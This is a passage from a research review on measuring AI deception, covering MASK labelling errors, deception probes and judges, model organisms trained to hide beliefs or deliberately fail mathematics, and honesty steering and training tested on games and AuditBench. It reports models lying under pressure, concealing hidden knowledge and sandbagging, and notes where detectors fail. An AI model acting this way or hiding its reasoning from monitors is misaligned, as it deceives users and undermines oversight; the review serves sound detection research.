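MASK's labels agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time (95% interval about 81% to 92%), but their agreement with an LLM judge was low. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave the judge the whole transcript, including the system prompt, and asked whether the model had lied.

The disagreement varied with the type of pressure prompt. It was considerable for prompts that privately give the model a fact and encourage it to mislead the user about it. For Gemma 3 27B, the judge often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. This surprised Smith and colleagues, because these transcripts contain all the facts a judge needs.

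In one of their examples, the system prompt tells the model that a church has rodents and that the staff know. A visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model says yes, then invents reassuring details, including that the animals stay in areas completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model told the truth about the staff knowing, which it did, but the judge counted the invented details as lies. When Smith and colleagues read such transcripts themselves, they frequently agreed with the judge.

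This doesn't contradict the 86.4% agreement. If Ren and colleagues' labellers, like the pipeline, judged whether a reply contradicts one given proposition, their agreement shows that the pipeline applies MASK's rule fairly accurately. The judge answered a broader question, so MASK can be accurate by its own rule and still miss many lies.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

MASK may also count some responses as lies when they are not. In another of its prompts, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if narrating a novel. MASK counts this reply as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to make anyone believe it.

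Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter various system prompts in real use. The Gemini models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B more readily accepted them as realistic. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. Smith and colleagues accept that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious. Even if a model can recognise a scenario as fictional when asked, it may not treat it as fiction while replying to it.

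A prompt can also change what a model believes, at least in the operational sense. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Gemini kept to this identity until they gave it strong evidence against it or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. When the prompt instead said "pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was enough to restore its usual identity. This also nearly always worked with MASK's personas.

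MASK assumes that a model under pressure keeps the belief it stated when asked neutrally. If the pressure prompt has changed the belief, a contradiction between the two answers is not a lie. Models dropped MASK's personas easily, which suggests that role-play is a more common problem there than changed beliefs.

### When rankings survive labelling errors

Smith and colleagues think these errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, which was to compare how often models lie, than for identifying individual lies. Whether they are right depends on how evenly the errors fall across models. If a model truly lies in a share p of its responses, a measure will report

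observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that the measure detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest responses that it flags as lies.

Suppose model A lies in 30% of responses and model B in 40%. A measure that catches 70% of both models' lies and wrongly flags 10% of their honest responses will give rates of 28% for A and 34% for B. Both figures are too low, but they rank the models correctly. If the measure catches only 50% of B's lies, B's rate falls to 26%, and B looks more honest than A.

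MASK's errors probably affect some models more than others. A model that writes long replies has more opportunities to invent details that the chosen proposition doesn't cover, so MASK may miss more of its lies. Models also differ in how readily they treat the scenarios as real, so role-play may explain more of the apparent lies for some than for others. These errors could easily decide the order of models whose scores are a few points apart, but they probably wouldn't change the order of models whose scores are far apart.

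### Whole conversations and the listener's beliefs

A misleading conversation may contain few false statements. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested which of five automated measures comes closest to human judgement in such cases. They had pairs of models talk in four situations: a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and a negotiation over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness from 1 to 5.

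| Automated measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of the speaker's turns that an LLM judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| LLM judge's average rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Share of turns that an LLM judge calls false | 0.609 |
| How much the listener's beliefs changed | 0.738 |
| How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs ended up | 0.788 |

The last measure, which Abdulhai and colleagues call belief misalignment, is

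(‖φ − b_end‖₁ − ‖φ − b_start‖₁) / n,

where φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b_start and b_end are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of turns the speaker took. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. An LLM estimates the beliefs from the conversation. If a buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and the seller's hints raise this to 90% when there is no garage, the buyer's error grows by 0.4. If the seller admits that there is no garage and the figure falls to 10%, the error shrinks by 0.4.

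The plain change in beliefs is 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the honest seller from the misleading one. It still matched the human ratings better than any measure based on a judge's answers about falsehood or deception. Perhaps most changes of belief in these conversations were for the worse, or people partly rated how persuasive the speaker was. With 60 conversations, the 95% intervals are about 0.60 to 0.84 for the change in beliefs and 0.67 to 0.87 for misalignment, so the study can't establish that misalignment is the better measure.

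The choice of measure also affects which situations look most deceptive. The negotiation had the highest average share of deceptive turns (40%) but the lowest misalignment (0.36). The charity appeal had the highest misalignment (0.51), although the judge labeled only 17% of its turns deceptive, so a speaker can apparently mislead a listener considerably without saying much that a judge would flag.

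Even a measure that matches human judgement fairly well may not give a stable ranking of models. Abdulhai and colleagues report the average misalignment of eight models in each situation when the models were not instructed to deceive. The rank correlation between the house sale and the nutrition advice, newly calculated from those averages, is −0.88, with a 95% interval of about −0.98 to −0.45. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct misled the listener most when selling a house, but was third best when giving nutrition advice. Leaving out the two models that had no training as assistants changes the correlation only to −0.81. Both situations used the same measure and the same way of estimating beliefs. The most likely reason for the nearly opposite rankings is that the models behaved differently as sellers than as advisers.

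### How researchers train a probe

Automated judges and human raters assess a model's text, whereas a probe uses the model's activations and so might detect a lie that leaves no trace in the wording. In *Did you lie?*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors. They train one of the probes, their version of the earlier Apollo probe, separately for each model in four steps.

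1. They collect contrasting examples by pairing factual statements with system prompts that call for honesty or for deception.
2. They cut the last five words from each statement and record the model's activations at the last five tokens (words or parts of words) that remain, at a single layer of the network.
3. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. They choose a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions.

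A common choice of classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that activations a come from the deceptive set as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + c))).

Training finds the weights w and constant c that best separate the examples. The vector w has the same role as the averaged difference v in the simple probe described earlier. To score a new reply, the researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens, excluding any written reasoning, and compare the average with the threshold.

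The threshold can affect the results as much as the classifier does. The original study of this probe reported that it caught 96% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges each reply by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

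The paper's own probe, Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it lied in its last message, so it can flag a model that falsely answers "no". A third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions put to the model after its reply, on the theory that a model that has just lied will answer them differently. The fourth is an LLM judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt, where the instruction to lie would be.

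### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on lies that system prompts led models to tell. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The tests covered 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

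A model that lies when told to may differ from one that has learned to lie in training. Researchers study the second kind with model organisms, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, rather than lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

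The researchers therefore trained 13 new models from two Qwen models. Some act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. One of these translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form of the verb, and stated in its reasoning that the user was female. Other models deliberately do badly at mathematics questions in English, or invent academic citations. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also tested whether some of the beliefs affected behaviour in new situations. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of new cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other. The models that did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

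On these models, every detector based on activations or answer probabilities did much worse. The table gives median results and, for comparison, the AUC (the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply).

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
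| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes had the same AUC on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest replies equally well. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was near chance mainly because its threshold, which was set using ordinary replies, was wrong for these models. A better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but setting one requires examples of the lies in question, which an auditor usually lacks.

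The judge that read the models' reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly an artefact, because they had selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. Both the judge and the researchers' own method of verifying beliefs would probably do worse with a model that kept its knowledge out of its written reasoning. Any method of proving that a model is lying is itself a lie detector, so the proven cases will tend to be those that are easier to detect.

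The probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues told a Qwen model to conceal the user's gender without training it to do so, and the Apollo probe still performed at chance. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on these prompted lies, so its weaker results on the trained models probably come from the training. Two probes that give similar results on trivia questions can therefore give very different results when a model may be hiding what it knows about its user.

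### Transfer between kinds of lie

Earlier work had found similar problems. LIARS' BENCH, a 2025 test of lie detectors by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies and varies what a lie is about and the reason for telling it. According to a summary by Cooney and colleagues, both probes and detectors based on follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of its settings.

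Some of that failure may come from wrong labels rather than from the detectors. In one part of LIARS' BENCH, models answer questions about dangerous biology or chemistry, and a wrong answer under a harmful framing counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless ones. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. The checking model disagreed with the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A wrong key doesn't always make the label wrong, because a model that changes its usual answer under a harmful framing contradicts itself whichever answer is correct. But the higher rate among supposed lies suggests that some of them weren't lies, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affected the results.

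Smith and colleagues found a different problem in an earlier version of the same questions. The user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to block the user's plan. Because the model admitted that its answer was wrong, it could be reasonable for a deception probe not to flag the response.

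It is also harder to label a false answer as a lie when a model has been trained to give it in response to a trigger. Asad and colleagues asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be correct. Low ratings identified deceptive responses well, with an AUC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested falsehoods and 0.89 when it did not. They then tested models from LIARS' BENCH that answer questions falsely whenever a message contains a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true. They may have been lying in the ratings too, or they may not have believed the answers were false, in which case the answers were not lies.

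Hopkins and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They collected about 200,000 responses in 12 settings and fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models, rather than training small probes, to report whether they had lied. Training on half of the kinds of lie raised the AUC for those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. For the other half, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

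The detectors' success on new kinds of lie seemed to depend on surface resemblance to the lies they were trained on. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw pictures in text also detected deliberately weak play at chess, another case of feigned inability. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told in role-play. If a single internal signal of dishonesty were easy to learn from examples, the detectors should have done better on new kinds of lie. Such a signal may still exist, because further training of this sort may favour whatever shortcut separates the examples.

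Nearly all these tests also use lies that someone can check against a fact. EleutherAI's review of a lie-detection contest, *aletheia retrospective*, points out that a model could instead mislead through its judgement, for example in how it weighs the evidence for a research conclusion. A judge less capable than the model might not notice.

### Why a probe's accuracy is not an honesty score

A probe's accuracy on a model measures how well the probe detects that model's lies, not how honest the model is. In Cooney and colleagues' results, the Apollo probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on Gemma 4 31B and 0.64 on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Gemma's lies are easier for this probe to detect, but that doesn't show whether Gemma lies more or less often than Qwen.

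But the difference would distort any honesty score based on how often a probe flags each model's responses. Suppose Gemma 4 31B lies in 30% of its responses and Qwen3-4B in 60%, and each probe wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. Together with the published accuracies, these rates determine what share of lies each probe catches.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed true lying rate | 30% | 60% |
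| Lies the Apollo probe catches | 91% | 29% |
| Rate the Apollo probe reports | 28% | 18% |
| Lies the Did-You-Lie probe catches | 37% | 37% |
| Rate the Did-You-Lie probe reports | 12% | 23% |

The Apollo probe would wrongly rank Qwen as the more honest model, while the Did-You-Lie probe would rank the two correctly. They disagree only because the probes work better on some models than on others, but a researcher who saw only the reported rates could conclude that honesty has several dimensions. Across the 32 models in the full results, the balanced accuracies of the two probes correlate at only 0.64 (a new calculation, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.81), so one probe working well on a model doesn't guarantee that the other will.

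Detectors worked better on more capable models, so if all models lied equally often, the most capable would appear to lie most. This bias could create a negative correlation between capability and honesty scores, or exaggerate a real one.

An LLM judge can have the same fault. The judge that read models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on Kimi K2.5 but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no reasoning before it answers. Without the reasoning, the judge could identify false answers but could hardly tell lies from mistakes. If both models lied half the time and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, it would report lying rates of about 50% for Kimi and 4% for Llama.

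In principle, researchers can correct for this by measuring each probe's error rates on each model and solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The correction's denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.95, the denominator is 0.90 and the correction works well. At 0.52, the Apollo probe's median on trained lies, it is 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 25 points in the estimate. The error rates must also come from the same kind of lie that the researchers want to count. If they corrected a count of trained lies with error rates from prompted trivia lies, the result would look precise but need not be accurate.

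## Whether honesty training and steering carry over from one test to another

Comparisons based on rankings, judges and probes leave the models unchanged. Researchers can also change a model and see which of its scores change. If a change that makes a model lie less on MASK also stops it from misleading other players in a game, the scores on the two tests probably share a cause, since the tests have little else in common. How much this reveals about honesty depends on what the researchers changed.

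### How steering works

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, derived an honesty direction in this way:

1. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.
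2. The model replied under both prompts. The researchers averaged its activations over each reply at one layer of the network.
3. They trained a logistic regression to separate the honest replies from the dishonest ones. Its weights, scaled to length one, give the honesty direction v, and its threshold gives a boundary m.

The usual method adds the same multiple of v to every token. Herbster and colleagues' two selective methods first compute each token's projection, ρ = h · v, where h is its activation. If ρ is above m, they leave the token alone. If it is below, they replace h with

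h + (s − ρ)v (target steering) or h + 2α(m − ρ)v (mirror steering).

The target s is the average projection of the honest replies plus α standard deviations, where α sets the strength. If m is 0 and the honest replies average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, target steering with α = 4 moves a token from −1 to 4. Mirror steering with α = 1 moves the same token to 1. Neither method moves a token at 0.5.

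### How adversarial honesty training works

CATCH (Continuous Adversarial Training for Consistent Honesty), which Chang and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the model's weights instead. It builds on the method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), which attacks a model by directly adjusting its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words of a prompt. This avoids having to search for a wording that works.

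Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack looks for a small change δ to the embeddings of prompt x that makes a dishonest answer more likely. With δ in place, the defence adjusts a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the honest answer more likely and the dishonest one less likely. In simplified form, the adapter minimises

−log P(honest answer | x + δ) + log P(dishonest answer | x + δ).

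The finished model needs no intervention while it runs.

### Transfer to MASK, *Among Us* and AuditBench

Herbster and colleagues applied the direction from their 50 scenarios to tests that look quite different. In the text version of *Among Us*, they steered only the two impostors. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, along with two measures of general ability.

| Measure | No steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
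|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about mistakes, new scenarios (0–100) | 24 | 77 | 62 |
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us*, games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 82.2% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against the unsteered model | 50% (parity) | about 9% | about 42% |

The AlpacaEval figures, reported in *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, complicate the *Among Us* result. Herbster and colleagues attribute the impostors' losses to honesty, saying that neither selective method measurably reduced capability. Their own benchmarks contradict that claim for target steering on Llama. The steered model scored 16 points lower on MMLU, and its answers to ordinary requests almost always lost to the unsteered model's. An impostor that bad at following instructions might lose without being any more honest. Mirror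 steering did much less damage, so its rise from 49% to 80% is better evidence than target steering's rise to 95%.

The damage could also have inflated the MASK score. Herbster and colleagues describe the score as the share of honest answers, but their baseline of 53.6% is close to the 55% that Llama-3.3-70B gets under MASK's official rule. If they used that rule, extra evasions or missing beliefs would also have raised the score. The gains were largest where the model knew the relevant fact or the prompt supplied it, and smaller for statistics.

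AuditBench tests whether an investigator agent can identify a model's hidden behaviour after further training has taught the model not to confess to it. The investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering, and 83% to 91% of the time when it could steer the suspect model with the new direction. The direction came from the original Llama model and still worked on these retrained versions.

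An earlier honesty direction did not help in *AuditBench* (2026), which computed it from a pair of transcripts that differed only in the final reply and added it to every token. Investigators who used it succeeded 35% to 39% of the time, slightly less often than those who used no steering. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had also found steering ineffective in *Among Us*. So a direction that separates honest from dishonest examples need not transfer to other tests. Herbster and colleagues tried several sets of scenarios to find their successful direction, each set representing different ways of being dishonest. If results on MASK or the game influenced which set they kept, those tests would be a weaker check on transfer than they appear.

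Casey and colleagues report that CATCH matched selective steering on MASK, *Among Us* and AuditBench and preserved general ability better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, one at a time. The best method against deception also helped in multi-turn audits and on a model 4.5 times as large.

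### Steering and CATCH in Four Bridges

Four Bridges is a harder test of transfer because nobody tells the informed agent to deceive. Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and Gemma 4 31B as the other three agents. They ran the game 49 times in each of six conditions. The opponents differ from those in the main experiment, so the rates aren't comparable with those of the eight leading models.

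| Condition | Deceptive runs | Runs in which another player entered the death room | Runs in which the informed agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Target steering, α = 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Target steering, α = 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Target steering, α = 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Target steering, α = 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

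At α = 0, steering still moves suspect tokens to the honest average, so that condition is a weak intervention. With 49 runs, the strongest steering's 0% deception rate is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and CATCH's 6% with a true rate of 2% to 17%, so these results don't show which of the two reduces deception more. They differ more in how the other players responded. Only 4% of the steered model's opponents voiced doubts, compared with 37% under CATCH, apparently because the steered model wrote longer warnings.

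The steady fall in deception with stronger steering is persuasive, and the share of honest runs rose correspondingly from 6% at α = 0 to 92% at α = 36. Silence counts as deception in this game, so the model can't have improved its score by saying less. It also didn't obviously lose the ability to play, since every choice of room registered and no action failed. Casey and colleagues still can't rule out some loss of skill, and in trial runs without a length limit, the model's private notes became more repetitive as steering grew stronger.

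This result comes from one model in one game. The two interventions aren't independent confirmations, because both are based on the same data, and the papers on steering, CATCH and the game share an author. If CATCH had been trained for honesty on different data, such as sales conversations, and produced the same result, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

### Dishonesty that spreads from narrow training

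*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (October 2025) ran the experiment in reverse. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then tested it on three parts of MASK and on the 180-item DeceptionBench. For comparison, it trained other copies of the model on correct examples in the same subjects.

On MASK items that supply the model with a fact, honesty was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics and 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics. For correct and wrong medical advice, the figures were 55.1% and 38.0%. Training on insecure code cut honesty on the disinformation items from 71.2% to 36.8%. None of the training data asked the model to lie to anyone under pressure, so the effect carried over to a different kind of task. The one exception on MASK was that training on wrong mathematics raised honesty on the disinformation items.

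DeceptionBench compares the model's written reasoning with its final answer, and there the picture was patchier. The unmodified model deceived in 26.9% of cases.

| Subject of the training data | Correct examples | Subtle errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medical advice | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

The difference between two of these rates has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Among the comparisons of severe errors with correct examples, only the 12-point gap for medical advice is clearly larger than chance would explain. Severely insecure code left the total unchanged because a rise in sycophancy from 14% to 35% offset a fall in the category called honesty evasion from 36% to 17%.

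The two tests also disagreed when bad medical advice made up a small share of otherwise ordinary training data. With 1% bad data, Llama's MASK score on supplied facts was 8% below the original model's, and a Qwen model's was 25% below. On DeceptionBench, Llama with 5% bad data deceived less often (21.1%) than Llama with none (25.7%), and its rate rose clearly only at 30%. General knowledge hardly changed in these mixtures, so forgotten facts probably didn't cause the fall on MASK.

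Herbster and colleagues found a smaller drop on the full MASK benchmark, where training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target steering then raised the score to 79.4%, above its original level. The same steering cut the rate of misaligned answers to general questions only partly, from 40.7% to 24.2%. This suggests that the steering direction has more to do with honesty than with good conduct in general, though it clearly affects both.

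### Interventions that move one score and not another

The simplest intervention is to tell models to be honest and truthful. Ren and colleagues did this with a system prompt, which raised MASK scores but did not eliminate lying. The gain was 9 to 12 points, according to a research proposal reprinted in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

This kind of instruction may work on one lying test and fail on another. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compared several interventions on Llama-3.1-8B, including its own method of editing selected weights. It used two lying tests, AI Liar and the part of LIARS' BENCH that instructs models to deceive.

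| Intervention | Honest on LIARS' BENCH | Honest on AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 27.7% |
| Honest system prompt | 66.7% | 26.6% |
| Steering | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Weight editing | 87.7% | 90.5% |

The two tests appear to measure the same thing when judged by steering alone, but different things when judged by the system prompt alone. Steering evidently changes something that affects scores on both tests, while a competing instruction also affects scores on LIARS' BENCH. A system prompt may give the model a second order to weigh against the order to lie.

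The same training can also affect two measures of sycophancy by different amounts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one. One measure was the increase in how often the model chose an answer when the prompt nudged it towards that answer. On held-out questions, a version of the training that works on activations cut this increase from 0.436 to 0.021, or by about 95%. On Anthropic's older sycophancy questions, where 50% means no sycophancy, it cut the rate only from 90.4% to 76.0%, which is about 36% of the excess over 50%.

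Honesty can also rise while truthfulness falls. A model under no pressure normally gives the answer it believes, so any loss of accuracy makes its answers less truthful. Target steering raised Llama's MASK score by 28 points but lowered its MMLU accuracy by 16 points, so the "more honest" model would have been worse for a user with a plain factual question. Steering doesn't have to reduce truthfulness this much. Mirror steering lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3 points, and Casey and colleagues cite earlier work in which honesty directions made answers to questions more truthful.

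### Why transfer does not establish a single dimension

Suppose a model's scores on two tests are

x = ah + p and y = bh + q,

where h is a shared cause, a and b are its effects on the two tests, and p and q are influences specific to each test. An intervention that raises h by k raises x by ak and y by bk. How strongly the tests correlate across models is a separate matter, which depends on how much h normally varies. If a and b are both 1, h has a standard deviation of 3 points across released models, and p and q each have one of 10, the correlation is 9/109, or 0.08. Yet an intervention that raised h by 25 points would raise both scores by 25. Similarly, a large dose of alcohol makes people worse at both chess and table tennis, but nobody would infer that good chess players are good at table tennis.

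Something like this may be true of MASK and impostor games. Steering Llama changed its results on both, whereas across the 12 models in *Lies We Can See*, MASK honesty and success as an impostor were almost uncorrelated. (The comparison is loose because the two studies used different versions of *Among Us*.)

The steering that worked was also very strong. On Qwen, the selective methods at high strength shifted replies by up to about 15 standard deviations of the honest training replies. Released models may never differ from one another by that much. The result for α = 0 is more relevant because this setting only brings tokens up to the honest average. Deception in Four Bridges then fell by 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 35.

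If interventions worked only through the shared cause, they would all change the two scores in the same ratio until one score reached its ceiling. Steering raised the LIARS' BENCH score by 52 points and the AI Liar score by 61, but the honest system prompt raised the first by 36 and lowered the second by 1. At least one of these interventions must therefore have worked partly through something other than the shared cause.

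### Obedience, caution and readiness to disclose

Even if results on different tests do share a cause, that cause might not be honesty. The most serious alternative is obedience. MASK's system prompts push the model to lie, *Among Us* assigns it a deceptive role, and Four Bridges instructs it to maximise its score and tells it that its knowledge is private. A model that followed its instructions less closely would look more honest in all three.

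One of Herbster and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. Steering every token, including the prompt's, raised Llama's honesty about its mistakes from 24 to 77, while steering only the reply's tokens raised it to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction to lie before the model starts to write. If so, much of the effect comes from weakening that instruction, which is a useful defence but not quite the same as giving the model a disposition to be honest.

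The AuditBench result is harder to explain by obedience, because training put the concealment into the model's weights. But all 50 scenarios used to train the steering direction reward admitting something, so the direction might represent readiness to disclose. That readiness would help on AuditBench and in Four Bridges even if the model were just as willing to state falsehoods. General caution is a less likely explanation. It could raise a MASK score by making the model evade questions, but it would also make the model say less in Four Bridges, where the steered model said more.

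Each rival predicts something that researchers could check with the same steering or training in place:

| Rival explanation | Control measure | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any large push disrupts lying | Random directions of the same size | Honesty scores rise about as much |
| The direction represents good conduct in general | A direction for another virtue, such as compassion | MASK scores rise with that direction too |
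| The model ignores its instructions | Harmless orders, such as to answer in French | It obeys them less often |
| The model discloses more of everything | A password it may openly decline to reveal | It gives the password away |
| The model plays badly | The same game with the crewmates steered instead | The crewmates start losing |

Herbster and colleagues already have a compassion direction for both of their models, so the second check would take little extra work. The weight-editing study used related controls when choosing its settings. It rejected any setting that made the model noticeably less honest when told to be honest, and it checked statements the model considered true separately from those it considered false, so a method couldn't succeed by making the model answer "true" to everything. *SteerCheck* (2026) goes further, with preregistered checks of whether a steering effect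 is specific to its intended target. Some checks failed, and effects varied from model to model.

Chen and colleagues' design could supply the broadest control. Their agents trained against ten failures separately, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Testing every trained model for all ten failures would give a ten-by-ten table of effects. If training against deception reduced deception on several unlike tests but did not change compliance with jailbreaks, that would be experimental evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. If it reduced all ten failures about equally, the shared cause would be something broader than honesty.

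## Studies of honesty as a trait in people, and models' reports about themselves

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about whether honesty is a single trait in people. The argument began because many behavioural tests of honesty hardly agreed with one another, a problem that evaluators of language models now face too.

### Weak correlations between children's tests

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. In another, each child received a box of puzzles with a coin in it, and the researchers checked which boxes came back without the coin. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) reports that honesty in one situation correlated with honesty in another at only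 about 0.20. At that correlation, two tests rank about 56% of pairs of children in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest or dishonest in particular situations and have no general trait of honesty. Some philosophers later used the result to argue that broad character traits don't exist. They also cited experiments such as Stanley Milgram's, in which many ordinary people obeyed orders to give what they thought were severe electric shocks.

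Roger Burton reanalysed the children's data in 1963, concentrating on the more reliable tests, and found a modest common factor. His result is consistent with the original figures. If six tests all correlate 0.20 with one another, their first principal component explains 33% of the variance, compared with 17% if they are unrelated. The disagreement was about whether a factor of that size should be called a trait.

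Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had relied too heavily on single acts. One act depends heavily on chance and circumstance, but their effects partly cancel out when researchers average many acts. If single tests typically correlate 0.20 with one another, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20), or 0.71, between the averages of two different sets of ten tests, so ten weakly related tests would rank children in much the same way as ten others.

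But the average of those ten tests would correlate only 0.38 with a child's behaviour in an eleventh, and even an unlimited number of tests would raise this to just 0.45. So the sceptics were right that a general trait is a weak predictor of what a child will do on one occasion, and Epstein was right that it can predict the child's overall record fairly well. The sceptics' point applies to a buyer who wants to know whether a model will misreport one coding task, while Epstein's applies to a regulator comparing models' conduct over millions of conversations.

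The averaging has to cover different situations. Fifty repetitions of the coin test would measure precisely whether a child keeps coins, but if keeping coins has little to do with copying answers, the result would still poorly predict copying. Similarly, running MASK ten times reduces the noise in its scores but doesn't make it a broader test.

Models may be at least as consistent as the children were. Zhang and colleagues ran three honesty tests on 14 models and found an average correlation between the tests of about 0.32, but 14 models are too few to show that the true correlation is higher than 0.20.

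### Newer evidence of consistency

Recent research gives more support to the idea that honesty is a trait. One study in the *Moral Character* review followed college students for nine days and asked them repeatedly how honest, compassionate and fair they had been. Reports from two points in the same day correlated between 0.35 and 0.74, and averages from the two halves of the study correlated between 0.66 and 0.97. These correlations are much higher than the children's, but they are based on self-reports, so students who firmly believed they were honest could have said so every time, regardless of how they had behaved.

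Isabel Thielmann and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring behaviour. In their study, 1,916 people took part in three cheating tasks, up to three years apart (University of Marburg, *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations*, 2024). Participants could lie to earn money or to avoid tedious work, and nobody could catch them individually (Boing Boing, *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat*, 2025). The researchers found "notable consistency in dishonest behavior" and attributed it to underlying dispositions.

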